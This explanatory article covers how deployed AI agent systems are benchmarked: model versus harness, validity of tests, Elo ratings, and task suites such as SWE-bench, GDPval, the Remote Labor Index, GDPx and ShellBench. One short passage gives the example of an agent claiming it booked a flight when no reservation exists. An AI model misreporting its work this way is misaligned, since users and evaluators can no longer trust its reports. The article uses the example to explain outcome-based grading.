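# Measuring the capability of deployed AI agent systems

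## What an agent system is, and what its score describes

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as opening files, running commands, searching the web and filling in forms. Companies sell agents for programming, research, office work and customer support. Developers and independent testers measure how capable these agents are with agent benchmarks, in which an agent carries out a set of tasks and a grader checks the results. The published score is usually one number beside the name of a model, but changing the tasks, the software around the model, the limit on time or money, or the grading rules can change the score even when the model stays the same.

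### One job through the loop

A small programming job shows the parts at work. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a page of documentation from the company that makes the Claude models, traces a job that starts with one instruction: fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. (A test here is a short program that checks whether other code does what it should.)

The model is the trained neural network alone. It takes in text or images and produces output, but it cannot open a file or run a test. The harness, which many engineers call a scaffold, is the software around the model and does everything else. It first assembles a prompt from the user's instruction, the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools. In a coding task, for example, the model reads the prompt and produces a request to run the tests. The harness runs them and adds the output, which shows three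 failures, to the text. The model then requests the contents of the code file and its test file. Next it requests an edit to the code and a second run of the tests, and all three pass. If one had failed, the harness would have returned the failure and the model could have tried another edit. Since they passed, the model writes a short closing message with no tool request, and the harness ends the loop.

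OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in the same way. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the Codex harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the prompt keeps growing. A single instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so on a long job the prompt could exceed the amount of text the model can take in at once. When the conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, and the model continues from that.

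The model chooses which tool to request, what to write in the file and when to call the job finished. The harness, or whoever configured it, determines which tools are available, what the model sees of their output, whether a request needs permission, what is kept when the conversation grows too long, and how many turns or dollars the job may use. Those settings can decide the result. In Anthropic's example, a cap of two tool-using turns would have stopped the job just before the edit, and any grader would have recorded a failure.

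An agent system is a model and a harness working together on a task. In their survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) write this as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, and divide the harness into six responsibilities: observation, context, control, action, stored state, and verification. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the harness and the model together.

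### From a job to a benchmark

The auth.ts job needs a few additions before it can serve as a benchmark item. The task is the instruction and a definition of success. The environment is whatever the agent system acts on, here a copy of the code with a working terminal. The harness connects the model to that environment, and a budget limits the turns, time or money. A grader decides whether the attempt succeeded. Because the same system can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, an aggregation rule combines the results of many attempts at many tasks into one score.

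Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. An agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. For auth.ts, a sound grader therefore runs the tests itself and ignores the agent's closing message.

In a static benchmark, a model responds once to each question in a fixed set and is scored against an answer key, so nothing it does changes what it sees next. A programming contest gives entrants short, self-contained problems and a common time limit, runs each submitted program against hidden tests, and ranks the entrants.

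Evaluators relied mainly on static benchmarks while people mainly used models to answer questions. Guo and colleagues give two reasons why those tests became less informative: the leading models bunched near the top of the familiar question sets, where small differences are hard to interpret, and a fixed question cannot show whether a system notices that a command has failed and recovers. Commercial use also created pressure for new tests. According to Anthropic, a team can get surprisingly far by trying out a new agent by hand, but once the agent is in production and users complain that a change made it feel worse, a team without tests can only guess and check. The fault might lie in the model, a prompt or a tool, and testing the model alone would miss a fault in the prompt or the tool.

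### Model, configuration, product

Suppose a developer reports that its agent solved 62 percent of a set of jobs like the auth.ts repair. The score describes the tested configuration, which is one version of a model in one version of a harness, at one setting of reasoning effort, with one budget. To attribute the score to the model, a reader would need to know how other models would have done under the same conditions. Applying it to the product on sale assumes that customers receive what the evaluators ran, but products have their own defaults, permission rules and safety filters, and they change with every update. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* also describes the product's user as part of the loop, free to interrupt, correct or add information at any point, while many automated tests have no user involved.

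In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examine when a configuration's score supports a claim about a model. They ask evaluators to declare a candidate boundary and a condition policy before running anything. The candidate boundary marks which components count as part of the entrant. The condition policy states whether evaluators hold the conditions outside that boundary constant or vary them on purpose. In their example, two models score 62 and 58. If both ran in the same harness, with the same environment, grader and budget, the gap supports a claim that one model did better under those conditions. If each ran in a harness tuned for it, the gap is between two complete systems, and nobody can tell how much of it comes from the models.

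A comparison of models should keep the harness fixed, while a comparison of complete systems should treat the harness as part of each candidate. For example, if a model produces a slightly malformed tool request, one harness might reject it while another repairs it and continues. The repair is a real advantage when comparing systems, and its makers deserve the credit, but it confounds a comparison of models because one model got help that the other did not. Zhu and colleagues borrow an analogy from motor racing, where a test bench can compare two engines but a lap time measures the car, driver, tyres and strategy together, so a faster lap does not prove that the engine is better.

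Evaluators who want to compare models therefore run every model in the same harness, called a standard harness. A native harness is one that a model's own developer ships, such as Claude Code or Codex. Zhu and colleagues accept native harnesses in comparisons between systems but warn against using one as the standard harness for comparing models. If a harness was built around one company's model, a rival model's score in it may mostly reflect how well that model fits the harness.

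A standard harness does not fully remove the difficulty. The paper notes that it may suit one family of models better than another, and a different harness can change the order of the models as well as their scores. Evaluators also cannot always give every model an identical harness. OpenAI's strict mode for tool requests requires a tool's definition to mark every field as required, while Google's Gemini accepts only part of the usual format for such definitions, so evaluators have to translate the same tool for each. The paper asks for components that are fixed or "semantically matched", and the second phrase leaves room for judgement. Results from a standard harness therefore show only that one model did better than another in that setup.

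Robustness is a separate property of both models and agent systems. To test it, evaluators keep the candidate the same and change its surroundings in ways they have announced beforehand, for instance by running it first on a frozen set of web pages and then on the live web. Rewriting the prompt can test the robustness of a model, but not of an agent system that includes the prompt, because the rewrite produces a different system.

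Zhu and colleagues recommend separate leaderboards for models and for systems, and reports that include the versions, budgets, retry rules and uncertainty behind each score. They make the case in a position paper, and their argument does not depend on new experiments. It seems right, but their category of "complete agent system" covers both the configuration that was tested and the product customers get, which are the same only if the evaluators tested that product.

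### Whether the test measures the right thing

A benchmark can compare two models under the same conditions but use tasks that have little to do with the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers, who have adopted their vocabulary. An ability such as software engineering is a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. A benchmark measures something else in its place. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with GSM8K, an older mathematics benchmark. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the key.

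Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability the test is said to measure. The bar exam is a standard example of a gap between score and ability. A high mark shows legal knowledge, but a lawyer's job is not to answer exam questions all day, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor remark in a passage quoted in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025).

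Content validity is the extent to which a benchmark's tasks represent all the important parts of an ability, rather than only the convenient ones. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives the example of a "tool use" benchmark that measures only how often calls to other programs succeed, because a computer can score that easily. An agent could do well on it while regularly choosing the wrong tool.

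Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts an outcome outside the test. A company might score two agent systems on repair tasks, then count how many of each system's changes its engineers accept over the next three months. If the higher scorer also has more changes accepted, and the pattern holds across other systems, the score has predictive validity for that company's work. A test's resemblance to the work does not guarantee predictive validity. A puzzle that looks nothing like office work might forecast which systems do office work well even when a test built from real office files does not.

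Benchmark authors have often left these questions open. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and only 53.4 percent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. The sample predates the newest agent benchmarks, so the figure describes earlier practice in the field.

Agent benchmarks also have more sources of error. Caban argues that the losses multiply. For example, if the choice of tasks preserves 70 percent of the valid signal, the simulated users 80 percent and the grading 75 percent, at most 42 percent is left (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). The percentages are invented for illustration, and the formula, which Caban presents as an unproven heuristic, assumes that the errors are independent. Caban applied it to five benchmark configurations but could not estimate the grading term for any of them. The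 formula is more useful as a reminder that careful grading cannot make up for badly chosen tasks than as a way to compute anything.

### Reading an Elo rating

Some agent tasks have no answer key. If the result is a report or a slide deck, a judge may find it easier to say which of two is better than to mark either alone. Benchmark organisers can turn many such verdicts into an Elo rating, a method that Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a rating R, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result when the players meet:

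$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

E_A is player A's expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. A 400-point lead gives 10/11, or about 0.91, which Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* describes as odds of ten to one. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The number 400 is a convention. The University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) explains that American chess already grouped players into classes 200 points wide, and that Elo chose the scale so that a one-class lead would mean an expected score of roughly 75 percent (the formula gives 76).

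After each game the organisers adjust the ratings. A player gains points for doing better than expected and loses points for doing worse, in proportion to the difference. The ratings are approximate because one number per player cannot capture everything that affects a game. Berg checked the formula against about 2.1 million chess games and found it largely accurate, except that it leaves out White's advantage, which is worth about 35 rating points.

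Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a test built from work tasks in 44 occupations, runs models in a standard harness called Stirrup and derives Elo ratings from blind comparisons of their output. Only differences between these ratings carry information, so the firm has to choose a reference point. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Fixing it at 1000 instead would lower every rating by 600 points and leave the gaps unchanged. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead predicts that the judges will prefer the higher-rated model's work ten times as often as the other's. It does not mean that the model does ten times as much work, or that a client would accept the work of either model.

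## The tasks: from repository bugs to paid freelance projects

The auth.ts repair is a small example of the most common agent task, changing existing code. In other benchmarks, the agent works at a command line, talks with a customer, operates a desktop computer, or produces a file for a client as a professional would. Benchmarks also differ in what the agent receives, what it must deliver, and how much work the designers have done before it starts.

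### Changing code and working in a terminal

SWE-bench tasks come from the history of open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The agent receives a project's complete code, called a repository, and the text of an issue, which is a problem somebody reported. It must produce a patch, a set of edits that resolves the issue. The project's developers had already fixed the issue, so SWE-bench uses the tests from their fix to check the agent's patch.

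SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench, with 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, 18 of them belonging to start-ups. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), developers' original notes were often incomplete, so human experts turned them into a problem statement and a list of requirements. These describe how the program should behave, but not how the agent should achieve it. The average task requires changing 107 lines of code in about four files. One group of tests checks that the problem is fixed and another checks that the rest of the program still works, although earlier studies found weaknesses in how SWE-bench-style tests validate solutions.

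The people who maintain a software project may reject code even if it passes every test. FrontierCode addresses this with 150 tasks written by the maintainers of 36 open-source repositories. The agent receives a description in ordinary language and must produce a change that a maintainer would merge. Automated tests check whether the code works, and an AI judge applies the maintainers' criteria, such as whether the agent wrote good tests, stayed within the request, and followed the project's conventions. A change that fails any criterion the maintainers marked as blocking scores zero.

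Terminal-Bench covers more than programming. The agent receives an instruction and a sealed-off computer that it operates by typing commands, and it must leave the required result there. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI reproduced a task from an early version. The agent fits curves to two peaks in a spectrum from a laser measurement of graphene and writes four numbers for each peak to results.json. The more recent version 4.0 has 66 tasks in software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media. Claude Opus 5.5 leads it with 64.8 percent, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* page. Artificial Analysis also runs version 4.1, which keeps the same 66 tasks and updates only the programs that check the results.

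AI companies quote these benchmarks as evidence of general programming ability. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examined the nine coding benchmarks in the reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Eight had enough documentation for the researchers to ask what ability each was meant to measure. Only two, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual, had an explicit statement of that ability. For the other six, the researchers had to infer it from the description of the tasks.

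They then looked at what the data records about each task in the seven benchmarks they could check. Six name the repository, but only four give the programming language and only two record difficulty. Terminal-Bench estimates how long an expert would need, while SWE-bench Pro marks some tasks as hard. Categories are more common but follow no shared scheme. SWE-Atlas sorts tasks by activity, such as refactoring or writing tests, and SWE-bench Pro sorts them by the knowledge required, such as databases or authentication.

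These omissions matter because success rates depend on such attributes. Earlier studies cited by Berndt and colleagues found that agents did worse on more complex fixes and in larger repositories. A benchmark with a larger share of big repositories than another may have lower scores for that reason alone, and readers can't check this without the attributes. The study is preliminary. One researcher extracted the constructs with help from a language model, and the team did not audit how each benchmark was validated. The study does not show that any of the benchmarks is invalid. Its more useful point is that a test of patches written to a given description provides little evidence about how well an agent can design a system, review a colleague's code or work out what a client needs.

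### Serving customers and using a desktop

In tau-bench, the agent acts as a customer-service representative. It receives a written company policy, tools for looking up and changing records, and a customer with a request. According to *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), the grader compares the final state of the company's database with the state that correct handling would have produced. The agent therefore fails if it gives a refund the policy forbids, however courteous the conversation. Later versions are harder. In the telecom tasks of tau²-bench, the customer also has to act, so the agent must guide them through part of the repair. In tau³-Banking, the agent has to find the relevant rules in a large, unorganised collection of documents.

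OSWorld measures whether an agent can use a computer as an office worker does, through windows, menus and a mouse. The original version has 369 tasks on real desktop systems, and each task has its own script to check the result. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 longer workflows. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 as the leader on this version, completing 44.3 percent of workflows within 500 steps.

In all of these benchmarks, a program can check the result, which makes them cheap to run and easy to repeat. Professional work often can't be checked this way. Two competent architects will draw different floor plans from the same brief, and there is no answer key to compare them with. Benchmarks of professional work have to settle how to recognise good work and which kinds to include.

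### GDPval: work from 44 occupations

In September 2025, OpenAI released *GDPval*, a benchmark by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues. It draws its tasks from the nine sectors that each account for more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it covers the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60 percent of their tasks are digital. The 44 selected occupations range from lawyers to audio technicians, and workers in them earn about $3 trillion a year in total. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation.

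Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own past work. The model receives a request, often with reference files, and must return a deliverable such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing. Other experts reviewed each task at least three times before it was included. The average task takes a professional seven hours, and the longest takes several weeks.

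OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and had experts from the relevant occupations grade the results. Each expert saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beat or tied the professional's. In those 2025 tests, which are now dated, Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 47.6 percent.

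The comparison was only partly blind. Claude models often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, so graders could sometimes guess the source of a deliverable. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement is probably legitimate, since experts also weighed style and layout, but a small difference in win rate may reflect who did the grading.

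A result near 50 percent does not mean that a model could do half of these jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues exclude work that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. They also put the full context of each task in the prompt, and performance fell when they removed some of it in a separate experiment.

Expert grading is too slow to repeat for every new model, so current standings come from GDPval-AA, an Elo-rated version run by Artificial Analysis that gives each model a command line and a web browser. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Under the Elo formula, a nine-point lead means judges should prefer Opus 5.5's work to Muse Wonder Full's about 51 times in 100. Each rating also has a margin of error of roughly ±26 points,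 so the order of the top three is of almost no use to a buyer.

Newer models do not always rate higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the previous version of GDPval-AA, even though Astra beat Sol on a test of business workflows. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol. It may have rated lower because it stopped polishing its documents sooner, but the turn counts alone cannot establish that.

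### The Remote Labor Index: projects that somebody paid for

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from projects that 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork had already done for pay. From 550 submissions, the organisers kept 240 projects with a combined price of $143,991. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a median working time of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200. The mean time is 28.9 hours because a minority of projects took far longer.

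The agent receives the client's brief and input files and must return everything the client ordered. In one project, it gets a scanned property plan, photographs of the site and a set of measurements, and must produce a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and photorealistic images of the bathroom. Three human reviewers compare the agent's files with the freelancer's accepted work and vote on each project. The project counts as automated if the agent's work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. The reviewers are human because AI judges rated the work much too highly.

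Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) reported a best automation rate of 2.5 percent when the index appeared in October 2025. By July 2026 the leader was Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave its rate as 16.1 percent, based on 218 of the 240 projects because the US government had restricted access to the model before the evaluators finished. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Scale AI's leaderboard now give 15.8 percent, or 38 of 240 projects, compared with six at launch. Claude Opus 4.8 follows with 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 with 6.3 percent. The leaderboard does not yet include models newer than Fable 5, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

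Better models account for only part of the large rise in the published rates, because the evaluators also improved the set-up. At launch they gave each agent a budget of $30 per project and a choice of two fairly plain working environments. For the 2026 results they used harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex, added the ability to operate graphical programs, and installed more than 30 professional applications. They also let each project run for up to 24 hours and had a second agent criticise the work so that the first could revise it.

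Most of the work still falls short. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but the 3D model it was supposed to show remained flawed. In the original tests, the few successes were mainly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. The automation rate counts every project equally, regardless of price, so an agent can raise its rate by completing low-priced projects. Scale AI therefore also measures dollars earned, the sum of the original prices of the projects an agent completes.

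### GDPx: eleven domains and a deliberately low ceiling

SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries, launched GDPx in early November 2026. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 domains: finance, law, quantitative trading, chip design, hardware design, materials science, biology, cybersecurity, software engineering, alignment (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and recursive self-improvement (using AI to develop better AI).

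SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* lists fourteen specialist companies that supplied the tasks: three for chip design, two for materials science and one for each of the other nine domains. Specialists are more likely than a general benchmark team to know what makes a job in their field difficult. But in a domain with one supplier, such as law, a model's result depends on a single company's idea of the work.

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 12 percent, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6. The ranking changed within a month. The update of 26 November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), put GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4. Gemini 4 Carbon fell to fifth, with its score unchanged at 10.9 percent. Safety filters lowered the scores of some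 of the leading models in cybersecurity, biology and alignment.

In finance and law, nearly every model scored zero at launch. By default, tasks in those two domains give no partial credit, so a model that completes most of a legal task gets the same score as one that completes none of it. When nearly all scores in a domain are zero, the domain lowers every total without distinguishing between the models. Kan and colleagues acknowledged the problem in their update by publishing an alternative ranking that gives partial credit in both domains and leaves out the three domains where safety filters interfere.

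Kan and colleagues intentionally designed GDPx to produce low totals so that future models would have room to improve, unlike on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which they call saturated. This is a sensible aim for a test that has to stay useful for more than a few months. But because they looked for tasks that current models usually fail, the 12 percent figure doesn't estimate how much of the work in these 11 domains a model could do.

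### Three benchmarks side by side

Agents' Last Exam, AA-Briefcase and ShellBench also go beyond the short, self-contained task, but they do so in different ways.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from projects submitted by more than 250 experts, whom the work had taken days or weeks. The agent receives a description, input files and a virtual computer with the necessary professional software, and saves its output in a set folder. A program usually compares that output with a reference solution hidden from the agent. Many tasks also have a gate, a requirement the output must meet to score at all. In a machining task, for instance, a cutting path that would make the tool collide with something scores zero, however accurate the rest is. The benchmark has 1,490 task instances across 55 fields, and the organisers published only about a tenth of the instances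 to limit contamination. When the benchmark appeared in June 2026, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness had the best result, passing 24 percent of the public tasks. Nearly every configuration failed all the tasks in the hardest group, named Last-Exam.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* has four simulated business projects, each lasting several weeks. They come with thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files, and the agent must produce 91 deliverables such as memos, presentations and spreadsheets. Each task starts without the agent's work from earlier weeks. Graders apply a pass-or-fail rubric and compare deliverables in pairs, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. The firm combines all three results into one Elo rating.

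ShellBench represents what people ask personal assistants to do. Koc and colleagues took more than 10 million requests from users who had agreed to share them, grouped similar requests, and used a language model to write a scenario for each of 233 large groups. Developers built 100 tasks from these scenarios, and four other people checked every task. Such careful checking is unusual, as only seven of the 26 other benchmarks in the researchers' comparison report that at least two people checked every task.

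| Benchmark | Task source | Length | Success rule | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Projects that professionals had already completed | Days or weeks for the original professional; tens of minutes to hours for an agent | Full credit, mostly from programs that compare the output with a hidden reference | 45.9% of 122 public tasks (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Four business projects built by industry experts | Several simulated weeks per project, split into 91 separate tasks | No single pass mark; a rubric and two kinds of pairwise comparison feed an Elo rating | Elo 1811 (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |
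| ShellBench | Scenarios based on 10 million requests to personal assistants | Median agent run of 1.3 to 2.9 minutes, depending on the harness | Every criterion in the rubric, or every automated test | 62.5% of attempts (GPT-6 Astra) |

The Elo rating of 1811 is not on the same scale as the percentages, and the percentages are not comparable with each other either. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 45.9 percent of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, 58.7 percent on ShellBench and 10.9 percent on GDPx. The model was the same each time, so the fivefold spread comes from differences in the difficulty of the tasks and the rules for success.

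Even within one benchmark, a system's score can depend heavily on the scoring rule. Snorkel AI reports two results for every system on Agents' Last Exam. In the same runs, Gemini 4 Carbon earned full credit on 45.9 percent of tasks but averaged 77.4 percent with partial credit included. The gap was wider on AA-Briefcase at its launch in June 2026. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported that Claude Fable 5 met more of the rubric's criteria than any other model, but met all of them on just 3 percent of tasks.

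The scores also cover different numbers of configurations. ShellBench's 62.5 percent is GPT-6 Astra's mean over five harnesses and three levels of reasoning effort, while the leading entry on Agents' Last Exam is a single configuration at high effort. Agents' Last Exam sorts tasks into tiers partly by how well current agents do on them, so a different mix of tiers would change the total score. Version 1.1 has a different set of public tasks, so the increase from 24 percent in June to 45.9 percent on that version does not show that agents became twice as good.

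In both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, human reviewers judged whether an AI system's work was at least as good as a professional's. In autumn 2025, the best result was 47.6 percent on GDPval and 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index. The two did not test exactly the same systems, but the tasks probably explain most of the difference, since many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects required video, audio or 3D models, while GDPval leaned more towards office documents.

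### Context supplied and context to find

Kan and colleagues object that OpenAI designed GDPval before agents were in wide use, and that this made its tasks worse. A published GDPval task for an audio technician illustrates their objection. The technician works for a touring band and must send each venue a stage plot, a one-page diagram of where everything goes. The prompt describes all five musicians. Both lead singers use in-ear monitors but also want loudspeakers in front of them. The drummer sings too, and needs a loudspeaker diagonally at about ten o'clock. The bass player brings an accordion and an acoustic guitar, each needing its own connection box. The prompt even gives the page orientation, the labels and which direction to number the loudspeakers.

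The task description includes every fact the model needs, so the difficulty is in keeping track of the details and fitting them all into a legible diagram. Before the model saw the task, someone had already asked the musicians what they wanted, noticed that two of them had given conflicting answers, and found out which version of last year's plot was still correct. A real technician would have had to do that work too.

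In one ShellBench task, the user wants a restaurant for a dinner party that every guest can reach and afford, with food they can all eat. The information needed is spread across a folder of saved web pages, emails, schedules and vouchers. A listing shows that one restaurant is open, but an email confirms that somebody has hired the whole place for that evening. Another restaurant has a table free, but at the more distant of its two branches. The agent must work out which records are current, check each option against all the constraints, and write a short recommendation that names the files behind its conclusions on budget and timing.

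Across all models and harnesses, 522 of 531 attempts (98 percent) chose the right restaurant, but only 152 (28.6 percent) passed. Another 331 failed solely because they did not name the required files, and they received the same mark as an attempt that chose a closed restaurant. These failures are real because the user had asked for the sources, but the pass rate therefore mostly measures whether agents documented them.

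AA-Briefcase poses the same difficulty on a larger scale, with thousands of files instead of a folder. The Decoder reports that weaker models overlooked relevant files or returned unusable documents. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from combining several sources. A model could draw an excellent stage plot and still miss such details, and GDPval would not reveal it.

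### Which work belongs in the sample

The benchmarks also differ in how they choose which occupations to cover. GDPval chooses them by wages, within sectors that make up a large share of GDP. For Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues started from O*NET and the Standard Occupational Classification, the US government's catalogues of jobs, grouped occupations that use similar software, and left out those whose core work is not digital. They expressly avoided ranking industries by economic size.

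Kan and colleagues consider both approaches a mistake. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where a more capable model is worth a high price, and they note that many ordinary tasks are already not worth the cost of Claude Fable 5.2. They conclude that anyone tracking the most advanced models should test them where they will have the greatest effect. GDPx therefore omits government, real estate and insurance, even though those industries are large.

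The argument is reasonable for its stated purpose, since a routine form that a cheap model handles as well as an expensive one can't be used to tell which model is more advanced. But the choice of domains rests on a forecast that GDPx cannot test. Its scores would be the same even if most AI revenue eventually came from inexpensive models processing insurance claims. The name GDPx also suggests broader coverage than its sample supports, since alignment research and quantitative trading are a tiny part of any country's GDP.

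Sampling tasks by occupation can ensure that every field appears, but it does not determine how much each field should count. GDPval selects occupations by their total wages and then gives each the same number of tasks, so the largest occupation affects the score no more than the smallest. In Agents' Last Exam v1.1, 73 of the 122 public tasks come from business and finance, computing and mathematics, health, and engineering. Law and education have two each, so a model that failed all four would lose just over three percentage points.

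The Remote Labor Index and ShellBench avoid some of this by starting from what people bought or asked for, but their samples have different gaps. Freelance marketplaces attract work that a client can describe in a brief and hand to a stranger, which leaves out most of what employees do. The Remote Labor Index also excludes projects that require talking to the client. ShellBench's requests came from people who had already chosen to use an AI assistant, so the requests probably lean towards tasks they believed it could do.

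Grading limits the sample further. Sun and colleagues reject a proposed task if the only way to score it is to ask a model whether the result looks right. Their example is designing a role-playing game with monsters, which has no objectively checkable target. They prefer a task that reproduces an existing game, because a program can compare the two versions. That task is much easier to grade, but it no longer requires the agent to decide what would make a good game.

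Sun and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the labour market earlier benchmarks cover. They used a language model to help match the published categories of 16 benchmarks to their own 55 fields. SWE-bench and OSWorld each covered five fields, Terminal-Bench 2 covered six, the Remote Labor Index 14 and GDPval 16. Together, the 16 benchmarks missed 13 fields. Agents' Last Exam covers all 55 because Sun and colleagues drew up the list first and then collected tasks to fill it.

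The map helps show that a coding score does not measure work in general, but it counts topics rather than activities. MMLU, an older static benchmark of academic exam questions, reached 26 of the 55 fields, ten more than GDPval, so by this count questions about law and medicine cover more of the economy than documents that lawyers and nurses produced at work.

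## The harness: how much of a score comes from the software around the model

A model can score very differently on the same tasks in different harnesses, and the choice of harness can change which of two models scores higher. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on the same 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. In OpenHands, an open-source harness, Claude solved 36 tasks and GPT solved 31. In Pi, a sparser harness with four tools, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38.

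### Splitting a score into its parts

A crossed experiment runs every model in every harness on the same tasks. The four results above form a very small one:

| Tasks solved, out of 63 | OpenHands | Pi | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 19 | 27.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 38 | 34.5 |
| Harness's average | 33.5 | 28.5 | 31 |

Statisticians write each score in such a table as a sum. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, defines the terms this way:

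$$y_{mhr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mhr}$$

Here y is the score of model m in harness h on run r, and μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect, α, is the model's average score across harnesses minus μ. The harness effect, β, is the harness's average score across models minus μ. The interaction, γ, is the average score of a given model and harness pair minus the sum of μ, α and β, and ε is the score of a single run minus that pair's average.

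In the table, μ is 31 tasks, Claude's model effect is −3.5 and the OpenHands effect is +2.5. If the effects only added up, Claude in OpenHands would have solved 30 tasks. It solved 36, so the interaction is +6, which is larger than either of the other effects. But Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so some of those six tasks may be luck. Only repeated runs can separate the interaction from the run error.

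Which term matters depends on what the buyer is choosing. A company choosing a model before it has chosen a harness needs the model effect, averaged over the harnesses it might use. The harness effect matters more to a team that has to choose one harness and expects to change models every few months. The buyer of a finished product gets one model in one harness, so only the total for that pair, including the interaction, matters. If interactions were always near zero, evaluators could rank models in one harness and the ranking would hold in every other.

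All these effects are relative to the models and harnesses in the experiment. Adding one very bad harness raises the effects of all the others, although none of them has improved.

### Experiments that found large gaps

The best-known effort to compare harnesses is the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, or HAL. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, at a cost of about $40,000. The harness that drives the agent plugs into shared infrastructure, which starts the virtual machines, records every model call and adds up the cost. HAL does not cover every combination of model, harness and benchmark, since only three of the nine benchmarks ended up with two usable harnesses.

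On two of those three, Kapoor and colleagues compared a harness built for that kind of task with a generalist one they wrote to work on several benchmarks. Models scored higher in the specialised harness in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the computations in research papers, and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 coding tasks. Some of the gaps were large. On the coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent in the specialised harness and 34 percent in the generalist one, and GPT-5 scored 46 and 12 percent. On the third benchmark, Online Mind2Web, which tests web navigation, which harness was better depended on the model's developer. Claude models did better in BrowserUse, which controls pages through browser-automation software, while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots.

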